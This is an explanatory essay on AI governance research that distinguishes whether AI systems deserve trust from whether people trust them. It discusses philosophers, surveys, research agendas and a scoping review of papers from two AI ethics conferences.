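# Whether AI systems deserve trust and whether people will trust them: two questions in AI governance research

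## Deserving trust and receiving it: the two questions

Research on trust in artificial intelligence (AI) addresses two questions. The normative question is whether an AI system, or the organisation responsible for it, deserves trust. The empirical question is whether people trust it, how much, and why. Philosophers, engineers, auditors and regulators work mostly on the normative question, while psychologists and pollsters work mostly on the empirical one. Both inform AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that guide how companies and states build and use these systems. Because the two literatures share most of their vocabulary, readers can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

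Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, use the example of a program that flags cancerous moles in photographs. A version that is right about 95% of the time is more reliable than one that is right 35% of the time. But investigators could know everything that bears on whether the program deserves trust, including its error rate on every kind of skin and what the manufacturer does when it finds a fault, without knowing whether any patient would act on its results. Even a flawless survey finding that nine in ten patients would do so would not show whether the program sorts moles correctly. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill likewise rejects the advertiser's claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong.

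Accuracy alone does not settle whether a system deserves trust either. In 2016 Wu and Zhang reported a neural network that identified criminals from facial features such as the curvature of the mouth, also with about 95% accuracy. Durán and Pozzi accept that this network could be called reliable but deny that a court could trust it, because a judge who sentenced someone based on the shape of their nose would violate that person's rights however often the network was right. Whether a system deserves trust therefore depends on what people use it for and on what counts as an acceptable reason for treating someone in a certain way.

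### From a system's properties to a person's behaviour

In most of this research, trust is an attitude in which a person is willing to depend on someone or something despite the risk. The risk is essential because people who have guarantees or proofs don't need trust, as O'Neill observed in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), from her BBC Reith Lectures. Trust is also usually for a particular task. Philosophers write this as "A trusts B to do X" and call it three-place trust. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, most philosophers treat it as more basic than trusting someone in general. In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill gives the example of a schoolteacher whom she would trust to teach the reception class to read, but not to drive the school minibus.

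Reliance is thinner than trust. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work, and a person can do that with or without an attitude of trust. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), describes customers who go on buying from the local shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves, because they have nowhere else to go. They rely on the shop and no longer trust it. (Many philosophers hold that reliance is all a machine can ever receive, since it has no motives; psychologists study the attitude people take towards it either way.)

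Trustworthiness is the set of properties that make a person, system or organisation worthy of trust, whether or not anyone notices them. Perceived trustworthiness is how worthy of trust somebody judges them to be. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) arrange these ideas in a sequence that psychologists adapted from a 1995 model of trust within organisations. Actual trustworthiness influences perceived trustworthiness, which produces the attitude of trust, which in turn leads to trusting behaviour, such as following a system's advice or delegating a task to it. With the mole program, the sequence would work as intended if the program were accurate, the patient judged it accurate, she became willing to depend on it, and she then booked or skipped an appointment based on its verdict, but any of these steps can fail.

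Patients may misjudge how trustworthy a system is because they cannot directly observe its error rate. They infer trustworthiness from whatever cues they have, quickly and often automatically, and even an irrelevant feature like a person's attractiveness can mislead them. Observers also differ in how accurate they judge the same system to be. Much work has gone into making opaque systems explain their outputs, but Everett and colleagues describe the evidence on whether explanations increase trust as mixed.

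Perceiving an AI system as trustworthy does not always lead a person to trust it. A patient may rate a program as highly capable and still be unwilling to depend on it, perhaps because she is slow to trust anything or doubts that its makers have her interests in view. In studies, ratings of a system's ability and ratings of trust in it do not correlate perfectly. The size of the gap is hard to measure because many questionnaires put "Do you trust it?" and "Is it reliable?" in the same scale, and averaging the answers hides any difference between them.

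People's use of AI does not always match the trust they report. People who report trusting an AI system often do not use it, which may happen when they are anxious about new technology or think the stakes are too high. Fewer studies have examined people who rely on AI despite reporting little trust in it. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural experiment in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their own judgements about equally after advice from either. Two decades earlier, O'Neill had similarly noticed that people tell pollsters they do not trust hospital consultants, but are cross when their operations are delayed. She concluded that what people do is often better evidence of trust than what they say, unless they have no choice, in which case it is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. Employees whose company requires them to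 use an AI tool have no choice, and Everett and colleagues accordingly warn policymakers not to take use of AI as a sign that the public trusts it.

Everett and colleagues define trusting behaviour as behaviour that reflects a trusting attitude. By that definition, someone who follows the advice of a system she distrusts is merely relying on it. A researcher who records only what people do therefore cannot tell whether they trust a system or only rely on it.

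The word "trustworthiness" is even more confusing, because its meaning varies by field. In ethics it means a property of the system. In much of psychology, which builds on the 1995 model, it means a person's assessment of the system's ability, benevolence and integrity, on which their trust rests. Both uses are legitimate, but they make a sentence such as "explanations increased the trustworthiness of the system" ambiguous. In the psychological sense, it could be true even if the system itself had not improved. Experimental economists use the word in a third way, in the trust game, where one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. The amount sent is the measure of trust, and the amount returned is the measure of trustworthiness. Some researchers have given an AI system the second player's role, although, as Everett and colleagues remark, such a system is unlikely to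 value money the way a person does.

### Four combinations

Trustworthiness and trust can vary separately, so they can combine in four ways. In the good case, people trust something trustworthy. O'Neill's example is the shop where she buys her socks, which takes them back without asking questions. She trusts the shop because it has made itself vulnerable to her, which she considers very good evidence that it deserves her trust.

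Regulators worry most about people trusting the untrustworthy. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for more than twenty years without any medical qualification, until a court convicted her of fraud. Durán and Pozzi think her patients very likely trusted her as a competent professional. They attribute this trust to missing information, since the patients' attitude would have changed had they known that she never went to medical school. O'Neill adds that such information is often missing because untrustworthy people hide it. They have to, since a fraud that everyone can detect fails at once. Her example is the financier Bernard Madoff, to whom supposedly canny professionals entrusted billions.

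People also withhold trust from things that deserve it. Some parents, particularly in Britain and Germany, refused the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella because they mistakenly believed it was more dangerous than measles. Durán and Pozzi discuss a different cause of distrust, prejudice, which they take from Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice, the wrong done to people when others discount what they know. A listener who gives a speaker less credit because of her race or gender may already have all the relevant evidence, so more evidence of her trustworthiness would not necessarily help.

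The remaining combination, no trust and no trustworthiness, is often a good outcome. O'Neill, for example, has friends who are honest and competent but so forgetful that she would not trust them to post a letter. Everyone involved is better off because she withholds that trust.

The grid is a simplification because trustworthiness comes in degrees and varies by task. The mole program might deserve a good deal of trust for moles and none for rashes. Researchers speak of overtrust when people trust a system more than its trustworthiness supports, undertrust when they trust it less, and calibrated trust when the level fits. "Not trusted" also covers both distrust and the absence of trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains that these differ, since a person can be suspended between trust and distrust. Somebody who has never heard of the mole program, for example, neither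 trusts nor distrusts it. A poll that counts everyone who does not report trust as distrusting will exaggerate the level of distrust.

### Justified trust and well-placed trust

Alemi's patients were wrong about her, but not necessarily foolish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust from well-grounded, or well-placed, trust. Trust is justified when it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and well-placed when its object really is trustworthy. A patient who met a psychiatrist with an established practice arguably had decent grounds for trusting her, so the trust may have been justified even though it was badly placed. Trust can also be well-placed but unjustified, as when somebody trusts the mole program because she likes its logo and happens to have picked an excellent program. She cannot justify that trust, because a worse program could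 have a logo she likes too.

(The encyclopedia uses "warranted" to cover both ideas. In AI research "warranted trust" has come to mean something narrower, trust that a system's trustworthiness itself brings about.)

Theorists disagree about what justified trust requires. Internalists hold that the person who trusts must have access to her reasons. Russell Hardin, a political theorist, held that rational trust involves a rough estimate of how likely the other party is to prove trustworthy, revised as new evidence comes in. Externalists reply that reasons for trust are often too many and too subtle for anyone to survey, and that it is enough if a reliable process produced the trust. Suppose a patient trusts the mole program because her hospital uses it, and the hospital vets its software carefully. An externalist can consider her trust justified even if she has never thought about the vetting.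 An internalist would require her to be able to cite it, and common sense supports this requirement when the stakes for her are high.

Trust might also be rational for reasons other than evidence. A patient in an emergency room, for example, might be rational to trust the staff because doing so keeps her calm in a situation she cannot control. Pamela Hieronymi objects that full trust involves believing that someone is trustworthy, and the usefulness of trusting them is no reason to believe that. Her objection seems right whenever trust is supposed to depend on how good the system is. It is weaker when someone has no alternative and worrying would only make them suffer more.

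The distinction between well-placed and justified trust matters for research because the two require different evidence. If an audit shows that a system is trustworthy and a survey shows that people trust it, their trust is well-placed. Whether it is also justified depends on why they trust the system, which neither the audit nor a simple survey shows.

### Where the distinction comes from

In 1986, Baier complained of a "strange silence" about trust in moral philosophy. She proposed that trusting people, unlike relying on them, depends on their good will. Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. People who trust, by contrast, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that later philosophers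 mostly kept "betrayed" but dropped "or at least let down", and so made trust sound more dramatic than Baier had.

Baier also insisted that trust is not good in itself. It helps exploitation and conspiracy as much as it helps fellowship. In her Tanner Lectures, she pointed out that the members of a death squad may be wholly trustworthy to one another. Their trust is well placed, but decent people would still want to destroy it.

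Hardin moved attention from trust to the person or thing being trusted. Durán and Pozzi credit him with defining trustworthiness as the properties of the trustee that give others reasons to trust. He argued that trustworthy people have an interest in keeping up the relationship and so treat the other party's interests as part of their own, which he called encapsulated interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the telling objection that a sexist employer may treat the women who work for him well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why he treated them well. The same doubt applies to a company that treats its users well only as long as it needs them.

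In her 2013 talk, O'Neill concludes that we should aim to place trust in the trustworthy and refuse it to the rest, which means judging whether people are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. She rejects the common beliefs that trust has declined, that society should have more of it, and that somebody ought to rebuild it. She calls more trust "a stupid aim". Madoff's clients, for example, had too much. She argues that institutions cannot rebuild trust because other people have to give it. Institutions can only be trustworthy and offer evidence of it that others can use.

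Polls are little help with such judgements. A 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in Britain found that 90% of respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists, but a patient can't use those figures to decide whether to believe her own doctor. In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018), O'Neill is puzzled that so many researchers study attitudes of trust without considering whether those attitudes are well placed. She thinks polls stay popular because political parties, advertisers and campaigners want to influence the people who hold the attitudes.

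O'Neill makes a strong case against treating trust as a goal, but a weaker one against measuring it. Anyone who wants more children vaccinated against measles, for example, needs to know how many parents distrust the vaccine and what they fear. Her reading of the polls also changes. In her lecture on auditing, she finds it striking that reported trust fell over the decades in which governments kept adding audits and targets to improve trustworthiness. In her 2013 talk, she holds that polls across twenty years show little change, with trust in journalists and politicians low throughout and trust in judges and nurses high. If the later reading is right, the audits neither lowered reported trust nor visibly raised it.

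O'Neill would also divide the subject a little differently. To her, "who is trusted?" and "who is trustworthy?" are both empirical questions, and the practical question of where to place one's trust comes after them. She is partly right, since testers can establish whether the mole program misses one melanoma in twenty. But the normative question also includes whether that rate is acceptable and what the manufacturer owes the patient whose melanoma was missed, which testers cannot establish in the same way. O'Neill thought research on whether systems of accountability make anyone more trustworthy would be far more useful than further surveys of public trust, and far harder to do. She is surely right about the difficulty, because a pollster can find out in a week what people say they trust, while a measurement at one point in time cannot show whether accountability has made anyone more trustworthy.

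## What each question asks researchers to study

A team that wants to know whether the mole program deserves trust needs photographs of moles with confirmed diagnoses, access to the manufacturer's records, and a standard for how many missed cancers are too many. Another team could find out whether patients trust the program just by polling them.

| | Normative question | Empirical question |
|---|---|---|
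| What researchers study | AI systems and the organisations that build, sell or use them | People, such as users, patients, citizens and officials |
| Main disciplines | Computer science, law, philosophy | Psychology, political science |
| Typical evidence | Tests, audits, company records, arguments about standards | Surveys, experiments, records of use |
| What counts as success | A justified verdict on whether the system deserves trust | An accurate description or prediction of attitudes and behaviour |
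| Example | Does the program miss too many melanomas on dark skin? | Will patients with dark skin follow its advice? |

Researchers can be justified in concluding that the program deserves trust even if every patient avoids it. A prediction that patients will avoid it can also be accurate when the patients have poor reasons for doing so. A psychologist who finds that a friendlier logo makes patients more trusting has done her job well, whatever the manufacturer does with the finding.

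Psychologists who disagree about how many patients trust the program can recruit a larger sample, but more photographs may not settle whether it deserves that trust. Two auditors may agree on every number and still disagree because one thinks a clinic should never use a program that performs worse on dark skin, while the other would allow it if the program still outperforms the local doctors. This is why lawyers and philosophers work on the normative question alongside computer scientists.

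This division of labour has drawbacks. Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance*, find wide gaps between sociology, political science and computer science on trustworthy AI. They would rather study the software a public authority uses together with how its officials use it and the rules that bind them. In one of their examples, an algorithm that the Dutch tax authorities used to look for childcare benefit fraud proved to be biased against ethnic minorities and people on lower incomes. A computer scientist could detect such a bias, but would need help from other fields to explain why an authority went on using the algorithm.

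### Which question the research agendas address

The word "governance" also has a descriptive and a normative sense. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, defined both in the slides for his talk *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019). In the descriptive sense, governance means the processes by which people make and implement decisions. In the normative sense, it means a good set of such processes, where "good" usually means effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive.

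Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda that concentrates on extreme risks from advanced AI, includes both questions, although trust is not among its headings. Dafoe divides the field into the technical landscape, AI politics and ideal governance, and compares them to parts of planning a new city. The technical landscape corresponds to the price and strength of steel, politics to the competing aims of developers, residents and businesses, and ideal governance to the master plan.

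Dafoe discusses the normative question mainly under the technical landscape. He lists properties people will want in AI systems, such as reliability under attack and openness to human correction, and asks how far outsiders could observe whether a system is safe. Without a way to check, governments could not oversee a company or hold a rival state to an agreement. He asks, for example, whether engineers could separate a machine's objectives from its capabilities, so that non-experts could judge the objectives and inspectors would learn fewer technical secrets. This research is about whether anyone could find out that a system deserves trust, and a system might deserve trust even if no one could show it.

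The empirical question belongs to the politics cluster, where Dafoe argues that public opinion can redirect technology policy against the wishes of those in power. For example, American intelligence agencies knew about Soviet progress before the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade the public that the launch was not significant. Public alarm still led to the creation of ARPA, now called DARPA, within months. Dafoe proposes scenario-based surveys to anticipate such shifts in opinion, along with studies of groups that have already experienced job losses or new forms of surveillance.

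Dafoe wants to predict, among other things, which public reactions could lead to "overly reactive policy and regulation". Surveys might predict the reaction, but they could not show that the resulting regulation was excessive, because that depends on how dangerous the technology is, a question for the technical cluster. Dafoe also considers domestic politics generally less relevant if AI with general human-level abilities arrives within ten years. His own example of Sputnik counts against this, since it changed American policy within months.

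On ideal governance, Dafoe raises both questions in one sentence when he asks whether researchers can anticipate the direction in which human values are moving, "or the direction they should move in". Pollsters could study where values are moving, but only ethicists could study where they should move. Dafoe therefore calls for scholars of ethics, psychology, global public opinion, culture and religion, and he describes ideal governance as the least developed of the three research clusters.

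Two years later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), whose 59 authors include Dafoe, addressed what outsiders can check. It starts from the observation that large parts of the public did not trust the leading AI organisations to regulate themselves. It argues that the organisations should change by making verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough to be false, which outsiders can assess with evidence and arguments. A promise to follow published rules on data use meets this standard more easily than a promise to act in society's interests. The paper's ten recommendations range from outside audits to public funding of computing power for academics, but none is to find out how people respond to the evidence once they have it.

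Their definitions help explain this omission. They define trusting a developer as gaining confidence in its claims because of evidence about those claims. A developer earns trust by supplying such evidence, and it is trustworthy if it routinely supplies enough. Somebody who likes the mole program for its logo does not trust it in this sense, so the definition leaves out whether evidence or logos influence people more. Brundage and colleagues do assert that passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the surrounding technologies, laws and institutions, and not because of its publicity about safety. This claim about passengers' minds is plausible, but the paper cites no study of passengers.

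The definition also covers only part of what makes an AI system deserve trust. If a manufacturer published excellent evidence that its program misses half of all melanomas, its claims would be trustworthy, but nobody should use the program. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that verifiable claims are only part of trustworthy development, which also depends on the developer's values, whether it involves the communities it affects, and what recourse it offers to outsiders. They want trust in AI development to be calibrated, meaning in proportion to the evidence. To check whether their proposals had achieved this, researchers would have to measure people's confidence as well as the evidence.

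*Project ideas* (2024), a list by Lukas Finnveden of the research organisation Forethought, puts the two kinds of work together. It concerns epistemics, meaning how people come to hold accurate and well-considered beliefs. One of its aims is for people to use and trust AI systems to the extent that the systems are trustworthy. To that end, Finnveden suggests working out how developers could train models in a transparently trustworthy way. A model might give a long justification with each answer for others to check. A company might describe its training method fully enough for outsiders to look for biases, though it would also want to protect its trade secrets.

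The next project on the list is a survey of what people would find convincing. Researchers would describe possible futures to government officials, AI researchers and randomly chosen Democrats and Republicans, then ask how trustworthy the AI systems in them seemed and what information respondents would use to decide. The answers could change what the technical researchers do. If people are well calibrated, developers can concentrate on making good systems, and the public will notice. If people trust AI too readily, someone should spell out reasons for scepticism. People's main worry might also be one that no researcher had listed. Finnveden warns that people find it hard to predict their own views in hypothetical situations, especially because their reactions will depend on how others react.

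Finnveden proposes moving between the two projects by writing a concrete training proposal, finding out how far it would make outsiders trust the system, and revising it. He thinks the most effective check would be to put the proposal into practice and see whether it helps the organisation build trust. That would be a poor test on its own, because an impressive but empty disclosure scheme could pass it. Finnveden adds that one should also see whether the scheme would prevent the organisation from misleading outsiders.

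Researchers sometimes use a measure of what people accept to judge what deserves trust. Forethought's *Design Sketches*, which proposes tools that would make it easier to track what is trustworthy, takes as a model the community notes on the social network X. Readers write notes that correct a post or add context, and X attaches a note if a large fraction of readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. Agreement across the political spectrum is probably a better sign of accuracy than a simple majority would be, because political opponents seldom share the same bias, but they can still share a mistake.

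The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), with which Dafoe was affiliated when he wrote his agenda, has since published an overview of research on public attitudes, *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025). According to the overview, public opinion matters both for the direction AI development and policy should take and for the direction they will take. The research it reviews, mostly surveys from North America and Europe, can directly inform predictions about where policy will go.

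Where policy should go is a normative question, and public opinion can bear on it in different ways. Survey respondents may report effects of AI that are otherwise difficult to measure, and their answers then serve as evidence of those effects. People may also be entitled to a say in what affects them. Dreksler and colleagues count public voice among the purposes of opinion research, but note that surveys have distinct limitations as a form of public participation.

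Even the descriptive task is harder than survey results suggest. Dreksler and colleagues distinguish what people think about AI from what they feel and what they do, and none of these follows directly from the others. Drawing on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, they report that the vast majority of questions in public opinion surveys concern what people think, meaning their knowledge and evaluative beliefs. Answers to such questions are a weak basis for predicting what people will do.

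### What two AI ethics conferences study

In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues examined which notions of trustworthiness researchers use in practice. Their article, which first appeared as a preprint in October 2025, is a scoping review, a survey of what a body of literature covers. It reviews papers from two leading AI ethics conferences, the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) and the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT).

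The review started with 241 papers from 2018 to 2025 that contained the word "trustworthiness". It excluded six extended abstracts and 25 papers that were either reviews themselves or discussed the need for trustworthy AI without defining, measuring or modelling it. It also excluded 167 papers that did not engage with trustworthiness closely enough. That left 43 papers, 31 of them from FAccT.

About a third of the 43 papers treated trustworthiness normatively and two thirds empirically. These proportions are a poor measure of how much attention each question receives in the field, because Mehrotra and colleagues deliberately excluded papers that discussed trustworthiness only conceptually, and much normative work is of that kind. Their search for one word would also have missed an audit that exposed a biased system without calling it untrustworthy, or an experiment that used only the word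 "trust".

Mehrotra and colleagues compared the 43 papers with the list of properties in an international standard on trustworthiness. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 21 papers. Accountability and explainability came next, with 12. Robustness and security appeared in four papers, and safety and reliability in three. Mehrotra and colleagues find the neglect of safety troubling because it is a key component of trustworthy AI in laws and standards, and they doubt that it makes sense to study a system's trustworthiness without it. Some of the imbalance probably comes from the choice of conferences, since FAccT has transparency and accountability in its name and engineers who work on safety can publish elsewhere.

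Other omissions are harder to explain this way. Few of the papers examined who sets the criteria for trustworthiness or whose harms count. The papers also gave little attention to regulation, corporate governance and market incentives, or to how trust changes after a system fails. These are serious gaps for anyone deciding whether a developer deserves trust. A hospital considering the mole program would want to know what the manufacturer stands to lose by hiding a fault, and a paper on how well the program explains its outputs would not help with that.

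Mehrotra and colleagues also found that the literature conflates trust with trustworthiness. Some papers assessed trustworthiness with accuracy scores, while others used questionnaires or counted how often participants agreed with the system's answers. Of the 43 papers, 34 made no explicit attempt to verify or validate their results. Five of the other nine used surveys, the most common method, but a survey can verify only perceived trustworthiness.

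The reasons for writing these papers help explain this confusion. In 24 of the 43 papers, trust was one of the reasons for studying trustworthiness, and Mehrotra and colleagues complain that the literature does too little to explore what level of trust would be appropriate. O'Neill's objection to treating more trust as a goal applies here, because researchers who study trustworthiness in order to raise trust may count an increase as a success whether or not the system deserved it.

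### Public acceptance as a reason to use a system

An answer to one question can be relevant to the other without answering it. For example, in a democracy, whether a public authority ought to use an AI system may depend partly on whether people accept it.

A city might want to use software to decide who receives housing benefit. Lahusen and colleagues point out that public authorities are the only providers of some services and make binding decisions, so an applicant who objects to the software cannot apply elsewhere. People who believe in democracy generally hold that people should have a say in the rules they must live under. If the software in effect applies such rules, residents are owed a say in whether the city uses it, and their acceptance or refusal is a reason for or against using it.

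Now suppose the city can choose between two equally accurate and equally fair programs, and that after public hearings, residents approved one and rejected the other. Auditors examining the software would find no reason to prefer either program, but the city would have a good reason to choose the one its residents approved. Mehrotra and colleagues make a related point about criminal justice, where they think fair procedure and legitimacy matter as much as accuracy.

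The argument also has a more practical version. If residents dislike the program so much that eligible people stop applying, it will fail to get the money to those who need it, however well it sorts the applications it receives. Dreksler and colleagues similarly note that some of the ways societies might adapt to the risks of AI will work only with public understanding and support.

The argument has limits. Residents' approval matters in deciding whether the city should use the program, but it does not make the program better at identifying who is eligible. A majority's approval also cannot excuse an injustice to a minority. If most Dutch voters had supported the algorithm that looked for benefits fraud, using it would still have been unjust to the families it was biased against. Dafoe names the tyranny of the majority and totalitarian capture as dangers that institutions for governing AI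 must withstand. Acceptance also matters less where people can choose for themselves. A patient who pays for the mole program privately has little reason to care whether most of her neighbours approve of it.

Even where acceptance counts, the poll shows only that residents accept the program. That fact is a reason only if residents should have a say, and people have to defend that principle by argument. The two questions therefore remain distinct, although anyone who answers the normative one for a public authority may need to consult polls.

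The main reply is that acceptance carries no such weight if people were misled into giving it. Acceptance matters because it expresses people's judgement of what they will have to live under, and people who believe a falsehood about the program have judged a different program from the one they will get. Alemi's patients agreed to be treated by a qualified psychiatrist, and she was not one. Similarly, if the city falsely tells residents that a caseworker reviews every refusal, they have not approved the system it actually runs.

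Companies that build and sell AI have reasons to mislead. They lose money by publicising their products' weaknesses, so Mehrotra and colleagues think companies are unlikely to deliberately design systems that signal to users that they are mediocre. Finnveden expects AI to become significantly better than humans at persuasion if its capabilities keep growing. People's beliefs might then depend less on what is true and more on what the systems' controllers want them to believe. If a system persuaded people to accept it this way, it would do very well in surveys, but those results would not be a reason to use it.

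However, the reply cannot require full knowledge, because nobody knows everything about what they accept. Voters support laws they have not read, and their support still counts for something. A more reasonable test is whether people would withdraw their acceptance if they learned the truth, which is roughly how Durán and Pozzi reason about Alemi's patients. Researchers could run this test by giving half of a sample the results of an audit and seeing whether approval is lower in that half. They would need an audit first, so here the empirical researchers would depend on the normative ones.

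It is less clear what should happen when people refuse a system because of a false belief. For consistency, a misinformed refusal should perhaps count for as little as a misinformed acceptance. But doctors generally have to respect a competent adult's refusal of treatment even when her reasons are poor, and the city may likewise have to respect residents' refusal of the benefits software. It can correct their mistake and ask again. If it disregarded every objection it considered mistaken, it could disregard almost any objection.

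## Philosophical arguments about whether an AI system can deserve trust

Asking whether the mole program deserves trust assumes that a program is the kind of thing that could deserve it. Many philosophers deny this. In their view, AI systems are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, just as numbers have no colour. The comparison comes from *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* by Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023). Even Thomas Metzinger, who belonged to the expert group that wrote the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), called the group's guiding idea "conceptual nonsense".

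The objection starts from a common analysis of trust as reliance plus an extra factor. Baier identifies this factor as good will. Karen Jones developed this view and holds that we expect the people we trust to be moved by the thought that we are counting on them. Katherine Hawley identifies the factor as commitment. She holds that trustworthy people keep their commitments and avoid taking on ones they cannot keep, whatever their motives.

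Requiring either factor seems to exclude machines. Durán and Pozzi observe that it would be fair to demand an apology from a friend who gave away a secret, but odd to demand one from a car that would not start. A car has no goodwill toward its owner and makes no commitments.

### Ryan's argument

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, breaks trust down into five components. The person who trusts has confidence that the other party will do something, believes them competent to do it, is vulnerable to what they do, may feel betrayed if they fail, and has some view of their motives. He thinks AI can satisfy the first three but not the last two. His argument runs roughly as follows:

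1. To trust someone, and not merely rely on them, is to expect them to act out of goodwill or out of a commitment to do as they ought, so that a failure could be a betrayal.
2. Only something with feelings can act out of goodwill, and only something morally responsible for its actions can have such a commitment.
3. AI systems have no feelings and are not morally responsible for what they do.
4. So people can rely on AI systems but cannot properly trust them.
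5. Nothing can be worthy of trust unless it is the sort of thing people can properly trust.
6. So no AI system is trustworthy.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 3 is hard to deny for narrow AI, which does a limited range of tasks. Ryan considered only narrow AI because he regarded general AI as speculative. The argument probably extends to chatbots that will discuss almost anything. They don't fit his restriction well, but a wider range of tasks does not by itself give a system feelings or make it responsible.

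Premise 1 is more doubtful. Some theorists hold that trust is just a calculation that the other party will probably do as expected, and an AI system could easily meet that standard. Ryan replies that this is only reliance. Following O'Neill, he points out that people make peace treaties with those who have broken their trust before, which a prediction based on past behaviour would not support. But this example is not decisive, because a prediction can also be based on what a former enemy now stands to gain from peace.

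Ryan's other evidence is about betrayal. The philosopher Herman Tavani imagined a robot chauffeur that refuses to run a red light when his wife urgently needs to reach a hospital. Tavani says he would feel let down, but that accusing the robot of betrayal would be unfair because its programming left it no choice. The example supports Ryan, at least for readers who share Tavani's intuition.

The argument that trust requires goodwill is weaker than the argument that it requires responsibility. Ryan accepts that people can trust companies, but leaves open whether they trust the company itself or the people in it. If they can trust the company itself, then trust does not require feelings, because a company has none. AI would then be disqualified only by its lack of responsibility.

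*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) reaches the same conclusion as Ryan. Hatherley holds that we rely on people when we predict what they will do, and trust them when we judge what they ought to do. Mainz objects that at least one philosophical account of trust allows medical AI to be trustworthy. This objection succeeds only if that account is a good one, and the two sides disagree about whether it is.

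Sceptics therefore need a reason for defining trust so narrowly. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) argues that the purpose of trust is to help people cope with being vulnerable, and that it can do so only if those they trust respond to being trusted. Animals and institutions may be able to respond this way, but narrow AI cannot. This is a better defence than an appeal to intuitions about betrayal, because it explains why the extra factor matters.

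The objection that AI systems can't respond to trust may also be easier for engineers to challenge. Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, discusses how to design a system's reward function, the score it learns to maximise, so that the system tends to prove reliable when people trust it. Such a system's behaviour would respond to trust. Sceptics could answer that nobody can hold the system responsible when it fails to respond, which again makes responsibility the main issue.

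### Why people's attitudes do not settle the matter

Chen also argues that the more people depend on AI systems, the more likely they are to feel betrayed when those systems fail. He adds that scepticism seems counterintuitive given how much researchers write about trust in AI, and reports a search that returned about 2,540 results since 2020. These empirical observations don't show that AI can deserve trust, because a driver may feel betrayed by a car that owed him nothing, and thousands of articles could share a mistake.

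Chen recognises that vulnerability is not enough, since people are vulnerable to tornadoes and don't resent them. He argues that AI systems, unlike tornadoes, have "derived intentionality", meaning that their states are directed at goals they take from the people who design and use them. This distinguishes a chess program from the weather, but it is less helpful against Ryan's argument, because if the program's goals come from people, then people seem the right ones to blame for them.

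Zanotti and colleagues note that people use "trust" and "rely on" almost interchangeably, and will readily say that they trust their bathroom scales. So English has a broad sense of "trust" that covers machines. Ryan can accept this and still maintain that the word also has a narrower sense, the one that matters between people, in which trusting the scales would be a mistake.

### Obligations that come from a system's function

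Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, reject premise 1 because they think it models trustworthiness too closely on human psychology. We can clearly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, they argue, and learning that it has no goodwill would not change the answer. (Ryan would reply that the answer concerns its reliability.)

They also consider adapting Hawley's view by treating a system's design as the source of its commitments. This adaptation has difficulty with bad design. If the designers of a cancer program left it unable to recognise the simplest tumours, it would still do everything its design committed it to, so it would count as no less trustworthy than a program that finds those tumours.

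Their own account defines trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations. An AI system's obligations come from its functions, which can be of two kinds. A design function is what the designer intended the thing to do. An etiological function is something useful that things of that type did in the past, which helps explain why they still exist. Hearts have the etiological function of pumping blood. Knives have both kinds of function, since their makers intend them to cut and people keep making them because they cut. If the two conflict, the etiological function takes priority. The badly designed cancer program therefore fails to meet its obligations, because people keep making such programs to find tumours.

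A system is maximally trustworthy for a task if its disposition to meet its obligations in that task is as strong as possible. Its degree of trustworthiness is how close it comes to that maximum. Calling a system trustworthy without qualification means that it comes close enough across the relevant tasks. Which tasks are relevant and how close the system must come depend on the context, so patients and hospital managers may apply different standards to the same program.

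This account could also explain why official lists of requirements for trustworthy AI contain the items they do. Simion and Kelp think a credit-scoring system should explain its decisions, because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores. A diagnostic system need not explain its diagnoses to patients, who would understand little of the explanation, though their doctors might understand a good deal of it.

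Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, considers it uncharitable to object that machines cannot have obligations, since Simion and Kelp's account needs only the sense in which a heart ought to pump blood. That answers the objection, but it also means that a healthy heart and a sharp knife are trustworthy in the same sense. Chen reports that engineers define reliability as the probability that an item can perform a required function under given conditions for a stated time, which is very close to Simion and Kelp's trustworthiness. Simion and Kelp show that something can be predictable without being trustworthy, such as a program that predictably misses tumours. Ryan could accept all of this and call the property they describe reliability.

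Carter's own objection is that the account gives the wrong result for some AI systems. It works well for cancer programs because their function is to represent something accurately, but many systems have other functions. The function of YouTube's recommender, for instance, is to keep people watching, and researchers have linked it to disproportionately recommending conspiracy videos. If every kind of function can generate the relevant obligations, the recommender is maximally trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching as well as it can, a conclusion Carter thinks no one should accept.

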